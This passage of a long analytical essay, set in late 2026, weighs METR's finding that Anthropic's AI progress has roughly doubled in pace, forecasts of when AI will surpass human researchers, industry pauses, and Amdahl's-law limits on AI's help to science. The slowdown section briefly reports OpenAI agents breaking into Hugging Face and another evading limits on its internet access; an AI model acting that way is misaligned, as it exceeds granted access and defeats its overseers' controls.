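The result depends a lot on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable changes to the analysis gave results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The index may also favour Anthropic's strengths. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's version, which depends more on mathematics. He thinks this makes it the better index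 to watch, since coding matters more for starting the loop.

A single good model could also explain part of the steeper slope. Zvi Mowshowitz says on his Substack, thezvi, that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well. On that reading, Anthropic has still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

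### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause this acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but don't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

A single invention can speed up AI progress even if AI isn't speeding up the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models first appeared in late 2024, early in METR's comparison period, so they can't easily explain a further change a year later, though some newer technique that is still secret might.

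The timing also fits poorly with the loop. The slope became steeper around October 2025, when AI was probably giving researchers only modest help, and METR accepts that other causes played a large part at first. If AI's contribution has grown since then while the slope has stayed roughly constant, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate. That is possible, since bursts of new ideas run out. A strengthening loop would more likely produce a curve that keeps bending upwards, and METR says there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen again.

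The public can't settle this, because the evidence that would help most is secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine the evidence.

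Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies speed up too. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

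Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But its safety policy commits it to stronger precautions once AI has dramatically accelerated its research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, provided the acceleration is plausibly due to AI.

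In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the twofold threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, though she hasn't seen the unredacted report.

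Where outsiders could compare Anthropic's public statement with its private one, the public statement was more cautious. That is some reason to doubt that the company invented the acceleration to impress investors, but it is weaker evidence that METR's estimate of the size of the acceleration is right.

### From twice the pace to a 1.7x speed-up

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7x speed-up due to AI alone. They work at the AI Futures Project, whose August model appears above. The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the causes multiply. AI's 80% share of a doubling is then

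2^0.8 = 1.74,

and everything else contributes 2^0.2 = 1.15. The two multiply back to 2. If the causes add instead, AI's part is 1.8x. Applied to METR's outer figures, the same method gives 1.2x when the total acceleration is 1.3x, and 2.4x when it is 3x. Applied to dprkay's slope of 1.63x, it gives 1.5x. Anthropic's own estimate in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, was at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz.

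Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7x speed-up in overall progress requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Much of AI progress comes from new chips, and these don't arrive sooner when researchers work faster. Suppose, as before, that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. Suppose also that research depends equally on labour and experimental computing power, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. The table shows how much more productive researchers would then need to be.

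| Uplift for researchers | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 7x | 2.6x | 1.7x |
| 12x | 3.5x | 2.0x |

On these assumptions, the early 2026 estimates of uplift are far too low to produce METR's result. An uplift of 2x would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2x. That is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, Mowshowitz reports.

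The gains reported in Anthropic's informal staff polls would be high enough. In October, employees who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae reports that METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, since employees put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

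Either AI helps Anthropic's researchers far more than most outsiders believed, or chips matter less to progress than assumed in the table, or METR's estimate is too high. We can't tell which from the table, but anyone who accepts the 1.7x figure should accept at least one of the first two explanations.

In August, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Someone who started at 4% would need evidence 24 times more likely if the speed-up had happened than if it hadn't, just to reach even odds. A report that is partly secret and whose own range extends down to 1.3x is probably not that strong. The forecasters concluded instead that something was wrong with their August model, and moved their predicted dates for AI researchers much earlier. That is reasonable if the model was only a rough guess, though they say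 they don't yet know why it failed.

### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would seriously limit Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the limits changed several times as it learned more. The details are redacted.

Computing power for experiments is the most plausible limit. The table above assumes that more labour always helps, if less and less, because clever researchers can get more out of each experiment. The opposite assumption is that some experiments simply take as long as they take. Suppose that half of the time in a project goes on waiting for training runs that AI can't shorten. If AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project goes

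1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) = 1.85

times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could then only double the pace. Anthropic's figures fit this assumption as well as they fit the table, since both allow staff who feel 12 times as productive at a company that is moving about twice as fast. But on one assumption the acceleration has room to grow, and on the other it is almost over.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to McCandlish's statement, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. People who have to read, choose and approve everything limit how fast research can go. METR saw signs that research done entirely by AI would soon matter more, which would remove that limit if the work is good enough.

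Anthropic is also only one company, and neither Epoch AI's index of public models nor Naam's analysis of OpenAI's research tasks shows a similar acceleration over the past year. Public models lag behind internal ones, so they might not yet reflect an acceleration that began inside the companies this summer. If the acceleration is real and general, it should appear in public models during 2027.

How much the loop shortens the time human researchers have left to contribute depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose AI still needs six years of progress, at its 2024–25 pace, to match human researchers. If the pace stays at twice that level, the wait is three years. If it keeps doubling every year, the wait is about 20 months. If the past year's gains came mainly from a few inventions that will yield no further gains, the wait could be close to the full six years. Cotra estimates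 that the compounding case, which she calls a naive extrapolation, leads to superintelligence within a year.

The next year of scores should show which of these cases holds. On METR's trend, Anthropic's index is now rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15 before October 2025. If the pace doubles again, the index will be rising by about 60 points a year in late 2027.

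## When forecasters expect AI to surpass human researchers

Published forecasts of when AI will surpass people run from 2027 to 2116. The forecasters disagree less than this range suggests, because many of them are predicting different events. The date of a forecast also matters. Several well-known forecasters changed their minds in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

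### Forecasts before and after November 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (A forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to come before or after the median date.) They changed their forecasts partly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

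By August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A company would rather have such an AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is a harder milestone than an automated coder. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI development significantly. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

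The group estimated the date in several ways. If research taste (skill in choosing questions and experiments) keeps improving at its recent rate, the date is July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does gives late 2027, and extending the trend in staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's full model, restricted to simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026.

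The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures. If those exaggerate the acceleration, the methods that rely on them will all give dates that are too early. The February date is also questionable because, in the typical simulation that survived, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the poor choice of ideas that METR and Ryan Greenblatt saw when they gave AI research problems.

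Other readers of METR's report reached more cautious conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%". In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If the same chance applied to each later year, his median would be mid-2028.

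In late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for this was 2040. Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

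In a post for Redwood Research in the spring, Greenblatt gave early 2031 as his median date for parity in AI research and development, the point at which losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people. He reported that Cotra's median was early 2030. METR's estimate of the speed-up is well above what Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so he has a reason to move his date earlier if he believes the estimate. Cotra's naive extrapolation from November, which reaches superintelligence within a year, is not a new median.

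OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but this is a goal rather than a forecast.

Larger groups tend to give later dates. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave a date between the two groups of forecasts for the first general AI system.

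| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | A slowdown would make it later |
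| Christiano | November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year | Development does not slow |
| OpenAI | Target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal, not a forecast |
| Cotra | Spring 2026, via Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | None given |
| Greenblatt | Spring 2026 | Parity in AI research and development | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies to slow AI |
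| Patel | Late 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None given |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
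| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 | Science continues without major disruption |

### Different milestones and conditions

The two AI Impacts rows show how much the question's wording matters. The date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though a machine that did every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. AI researchers seem to answer differently when they picture a whole job instead of its separate tasks, and neither answer can be a precise forecast of when AI will surpass human researchers.

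Other milestones include abilities that most researchers don't need. An AI that could do all AI research would still miss the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone if it were worse than good lawyers at law. Metaculus's general AI system must be able to assemble a model car. The forecasts that concern only AI research are much closer together, with medians from 2027 to early 2031.

However, those forecasters often draw on the same evidence, and they belong to a fairly small community. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Greenblatt and Lifland read each other's drafts. Even people in AI safety generally agree that extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

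The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that most of its expert panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without this assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It reaches 50% only at the date by which the conditional forecast gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, so the panel expects AGI even later than 2050 suggests.

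### AI research and all other research

The most important disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. Erdil says he and Kokotajlo differ mainly on how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI speeds up AI research without more chips and brings, for example, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would mostly disappear as progress accelerated.

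Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report can't settle when AI will surpass human researchers, because it concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. People with late forecasts often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think it will then lack data from other fields. The report gives people who believed this before November no reason to change their minds.

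Davidson (2026) also separates the questions in *Updates from METR report*, taking METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more doubtful. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they estimate that new ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved suddenly by working through many fairly easy ideas with unusual persistence.

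A 2027 forecast for a superhuman AI researcher may not apply to fields outside machine learning, because such a system would first threaten the jobs of the people who build AI. Greenblatt's median forecast for a milestone that includes manufacturing and laboratory-based fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology was late 2034, almost four years after his median for AI research.

### How insiders reason

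Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes an excellent programmer, then takes over parts of research projects while people direct them, and finally runs whole projects. One company researcher said a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good" at machine learning research.

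The evidence since then supports the first half of that path better than the second. AI has become much better at programming, but it has improved more slowly at choosing questions and ideas. If becoming good at programming also gives AI good judgement, the company researcher's forecast follows. Otherwise, AI could automate engineering years before research.

University researchers were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the companies, but we can't tell from the interviews how common either view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations from other participants.

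Company staff know things that outsiders don't, such as how well their unreleased models perform. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research in-house, at least at first. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) that company staff had been warning about fast progress for months, so outsiders should have expected METR to find it.

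But inside knowledge doesn't lead everyone to the same date. Erdil works at one of the leading companies and expects full automation in 2040, while Kokotajlo works at an independent group and expects superintelligence next year. Knowing how good the newest models are helps more with forecasting the next year than with predicting whether AI that is good at AI research will soon be good at everything else, since nobody has yet seen such an AI.

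### Track records

Kokotajlo has a better record than most. In 2021, he published a year-by-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges almost entirely right. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. Scott Alexander, who wrote the favorable assessment, was not impartial, as he helped write Kokotajlo's next forecast.

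That forecast was AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025. In it, AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence about a year later. When Kokotajlo and Lifland began writing it in 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do all human cognitive work was 2027. By the time they published, his median had moved later, Lifland said in the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median when the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

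AI progress appears to be behind the AI 2027 scenario on some measures and ahead on others. Lifland and colleagues later estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as the scenario. The scenario starts in mid-2025 and reaches automated coding about 20 months later. At 65% of that speed, automated coding would take about 31 months and arrive in early 2028. By November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI was speeding up AI progress as much as the scenario had predicted for April 2027. Ramez Naam's analysis of OpenAI's research tasks suggests slower progress, because AI was completing far shorter tasks than the scenario implied.

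The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group had become less confident that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate coding. Less than a year later, METR reported such a speed-up, and the group moved its forecasts much earlier.

Greenblatt made a similar reversal. He had thought that the best models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that they had not. In early 2026, stronger models led him to raise his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He said this estimate was unstable and that he had changed his mind again, moderately, within a week.

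In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Greenblatt gave this prediction a 6% chance. He then worked backwards to find what AI would have to do along the way, so that the forecast could be tested before its deadline.

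For Anthropic's prediction to be on schedule, AI would have had to make research engineers about 5 times as fast by September 2026 and complete most engineering tasks that take people many months. In Anthropic's October polls, staff claimed a speedup of more than 5 times, though such polls are weak evidence. But OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of OpenAI's own four-to-eight-hour tasks that month. Unless Anthropic's systems are far better than OpenAI's, its prediction will probably prove too early.

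Greenblatt's post, however, was too cautious about benchmarks. The trend he used gave a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but METR's new tasks suggest that models reached about 40 hours by the autumn. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert in its survey also substantially underestimates progress. Christiano says the clearest mistake in his past predictions is that progress "moved way faster than I anticipated" (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

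These errors are a good reason to move a late forecast earlier, but we can't infer from them how much earlier. AI's benchmark scores have mostly improved faster than experts expected, but AI has not yet automated even software engineering, which the boldest forecasters expected soon. A forecaster who was wrong about when AI would win a mathematics competition could still be right that AI will take a long time to replace researchers.

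### How much time a slowdown could add

Most early forecasts assume that AI companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an OpenAI agent evaded limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training in which its most capable models used tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

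These pauses seem to have delayed AI development by weeks or months, not years. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released newer versions of its Astra and Sol models by late November. Anthropic finished training two new internal models between August and October, and METR still found that the company's progress had sped up. The companies mainly wanted time to make their systems safer, not to postpone AI that surpasses people.

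In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for all the leading AI companies to slow down together, which he hopes would gain an extra year or two. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, did not. Trump has since signed an accord with six technology companies that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence.

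An agreement that gave Amodei his extra year or two would matter most to people with early forecasts. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 has about one year left, and the agreement would double or triple that time. Erdil expects a wait of about 13 years, which the agreement would lengthen by 8% to 15%.

A one-year pause could delay AI by less than a year if the supply of chips kept growing. Suppose that companies stop training models and improving algorithms for a year, while the supply of chips grows 2.5x. If algorithms normally improve 3x a year, chips account for 45% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. Companies could therefore recover 45% of the lost progress as soon as they resumed, and the pause would delay AI by only six and a half months. For a longer delay, they would also have to buy fewer chips.

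A pause at one company achieves even less, because a rival can overtake it. Christiano also thinks AI companies are not secure enough to keep China from stealing a dangerous model, and that a company whose model was stolen would find it very hard to stay paused. This is one of his reasons for slowing down now, before such a model exists. Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

An agreement would also need a way to measure progress. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after basic training. Companies could compare perplexity fairly easily. But much of AI's recent improvement in reasoning came from reinforcement learning and from giving models more computing power when they are used, so a company could keep to a perplexity limit and still build an AI that is much better at research.

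### Turning the forecasts into probabilities

Probabilities for several dates show a forecaster's uncertainty better than a single date does. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He forecasts adoption separately, giving a 50% chance that such AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years.

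The same can be done with several forecasters if they all predict the same event. In the table, that event is AI becoming able to do AI research without people. The fast view follows Lifland and colleagues, the middle view Greenblatt's spring forecast, and the slow view Erdil. Only the middle view's 30% and 50% and the slow view's 50% by 2040 come from these forecasters. The other numbers are illustrative guesses. The slow view is probably later than Erdil's own forecast for AI research would be, since his date is for full automation.

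| Arrives by the end of | Fast view | Middle view | Slow view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 55% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | 75% | 30% | 10% | 38% |
| 2030 | 88% | 50% | 20% | 53% |
| 2035 | 95% | 70% | 35% | 67% |
| 2040 | 97% | 80% | 50% | 76% |

The average column gives each view equal weight. In general, if view i has weight wᵢ and gives a probability pᵢ(t) that the event happens by time t, the combined probability is

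P(t) = w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + w₃p₃(t),

where the weights add up to 1. The combined median is in the second half of 2030, but there is a one-in-four chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 and about the same chance that it has not happened by 2040.

Averaging the three median dates would give 2033 instead, but one extreme forecast can shift the average a lot. If the slow view's median moved from 2040 to 2100, the average date would move 20 years later, while the median of the combined probabilities would move only about a year.

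The weights are a matter of judgement. Someone who trusts METR's report might give the fast view half the weight and the others a quarter each, which brings the median forward to spring 2029. The calculation should also include the chance of a slowdown. With equal weights and a 30% chance of an agreement that delays everything by two years, the probability by the end of 2028 falls from 38% to 27%.

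The probabilities should also change as time passes. Suppose that 2027 ends and AI still can't do AI research without people. Under the fast view, that outcome had only a 45% chance, so the view's weight should fall from a third to a fifth, which would move the combined median from 2030 to mid-2034. Because one uneventful year can move a sensible forecast by almost four years, forecasters who changed their dates by several years in 2025 and 2026 were not necessarily careless.

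Forecasting the same event in another field requires adding the time AI takes to spread there from AI research, but medians can't simply be added. If two stages each have a median of two years and the same chance of ending in any given month, the median for the total is about 4.8 years, because a long delay in either stage delays the whole. For the same reason, the gap between two medians in the first table overstates the likely wait between the events. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and for top-expert-dominating AI were about three and a half years apart, but if parity comes before 2035, his median wait between them is only about 1.75 years.

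## Why people may still contribute after AI is better

The forecasts predict when AI will become better than people at research. None of them tests whether people will then stop contributing to knowledge, which the argument for a short research window also depends on. People might still contribute because AI can't speed up every step of a project, because AI has more valuable things to do, because people make different mistakes than AI does, or because people want to understand the results themselves.

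### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a computation faster leaves the other parts as slow as before. The same is true of a research project. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI can do a fraction p of it, s times as fast as people can. That fraction now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project therefore goes

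1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. However fast AI becomes, p/s can't fall below zero, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). If AI does 90% of a project in no time at all, the project goes 10 times as fast. A project that took 20 months then takes two, and people are at work for the whole of both.

| Share of the project AI does | AI twice as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | No limit on AI's speed |
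|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 1.8x | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 2.0x | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

If AI does 90% of a project 100 times as fast as people, the human part takes up 92% of the project's new total time. Making the AI even faster would barely speed up the project, because the human part limits the overall speedup to 10x. Handing AI another 9% of the project would raise that limit to 100x, so laboratories have a strong reason to automate the steps that people still do.

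The law also suggests that human contribution could end suddenly. As the human share of the work shrinks, each researcher gets more done: up to twice as much when AI does half the work, and up to 100 times as much when it does 99%. But nothing in the formula keeps the human share above zero, and if AI takes over the last 1%, people go from setting the pace of research to contributing nothing. Researchers could therefore be at their most productive just before they are no longer needed, which would fit Gowers's "brief but enjoyable era."

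### Steps that AI cannot hurry

A slow step keeps people in research only if people have to do it. Cells that take three weeks to grow delay an AI as much as a human researcher, so the wait slows AI's discoveries without reserving any for people.

Laboratories also have slow steps that do need people, at least for now. Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, proposed a glaucoma drug as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a disease that damages sight. People ran the bench experiments, according to R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program*. Google's Co-Scientist took two days to produce a hypothesis that matched a mechanism a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing. The team's work included testing the mechanism, which Co-Scientist did not do.

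Noah Smith, an economics writer, describes a similar case on Noahpinion. OpenAI had thousands of agents analyse how disrupting different genes affects cells in the mouse brain. Its researchers thought this work would take people months to a year. Laboratories still have to test the leads the agents produced.

Suppose a biology project takes a year, with three months of reading, planning and analysis and nine months at the bench. AI that did the first part instantly would only shorten the project to nine months. People would still be needed at the bench, but if AI had also planned the experiments, they would be contributing more as technicians than as scientists. King's robots have already done such work in narrow areas.

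Clinical trials can be even slower. A trial to test whether a drug prevents deaths over five years has to last at least five years. If finding a drug takes two years and testing it in people takes eight, even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.25 times as fast.

AI could help much more by choosing better drugs to test. If it raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many treatments, even if each trial took just as long. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this kind of gain because it applies to a fixed list of steps. Trials will still need people, though mainly as patients, even if AI designs and analyses them.

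Checking results depends more on researchers' own judgement. Coding agents have cut some tests of experimental tools at OpenAI from several days to one, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). But the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct. When a person has to read every result, adding agents mostly means more results waiting to be checked. The proof checker Lean has already removed much of this work from mathematics, though, and better automatic checks could do the same in other fields.

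Smith accepts that some essential task, such as long-term conceptual thinking, might continue to need people for much longer, but he would bet against it.

### What working scientists report

Surveys suggest that bottlenecks are already limiting what AI adds to research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and on more than 2,600 specialised AI models. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means working about 1.2 times as fast. They also reported having a larger backlog of untested hypotheses, spending a lot of time checking AI's output, and drifting towards safer questions.

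When there is a backlog of untested hypotheses, choosing among them matters more than thinking of new ones. If a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and already has 30, another is worth having only if it ranks among the best 10. AI still seems better at producing ideas than at judging them, so a backlog gives researchers with good judgement more to contribute.

Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Google sells AI to scientists. The scientists also estimated the time savings themselves, so the estimates may be too high. The bottlenecks are easier to believe because they make Google's product look less useful.

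OpenAI published its own study in November. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages about science. Scientists exploring a direction often asked AI what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

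The researchers in the study followed up on AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a web page that summarises the study, reports that 68% had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

OpenAI also surveyed about 250 scientists, who estimated that ChatGPT let them complete research tasks nearly twice as fast. But about 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

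OpenAI's survey asked respondents to imagine an important discovery in their field that would take 10 years without AI. Almost 98% expected AI to bring it sooner, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes as an expectation, not a measured acceleration. About half thought AI could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years, according to Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (2026).

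Amdahl's law shows what these answers imply together. Doing some tasks twice as fast turns 10 years into seven only if those tasks make up 60% of the work, since 1/(0.4 + 0.6/2) = 10/7. Even doing every task twice as fast would take five years, so that speedup can't turn 10 years into four. The most hopeful scientists must expect AI either to improve a great deal or to find a shorter route to the discovery.

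The study's three authors all have paid roles at OpenAI, and no outside experts have peer-reviewed it. Al Bayan adds that the scientists had chosen to join the plan, and that software classified their messages without anyone checking the results. Scientists also expected AI to speed up discovery when it was far weaker, so their optimism now is weak evidence about today's AI. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,999 researchers and clinicians in the winter of 2023–24, and 95% thought AI would speed up discovery, though only 31% used it for work, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI is already firmly anchored in science, according to survey*.

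*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) uses publication records, which don't depend on scientists' opinions of AI. It covers 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025, each of which lists what every author did. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the number of authors sharing a task fell below its earlier trend, especially for forming ideas, carrying out the work and writing. Authors also took on a narrower range of tasks. Both changes were concentrated in teams whose members had never worked together before.

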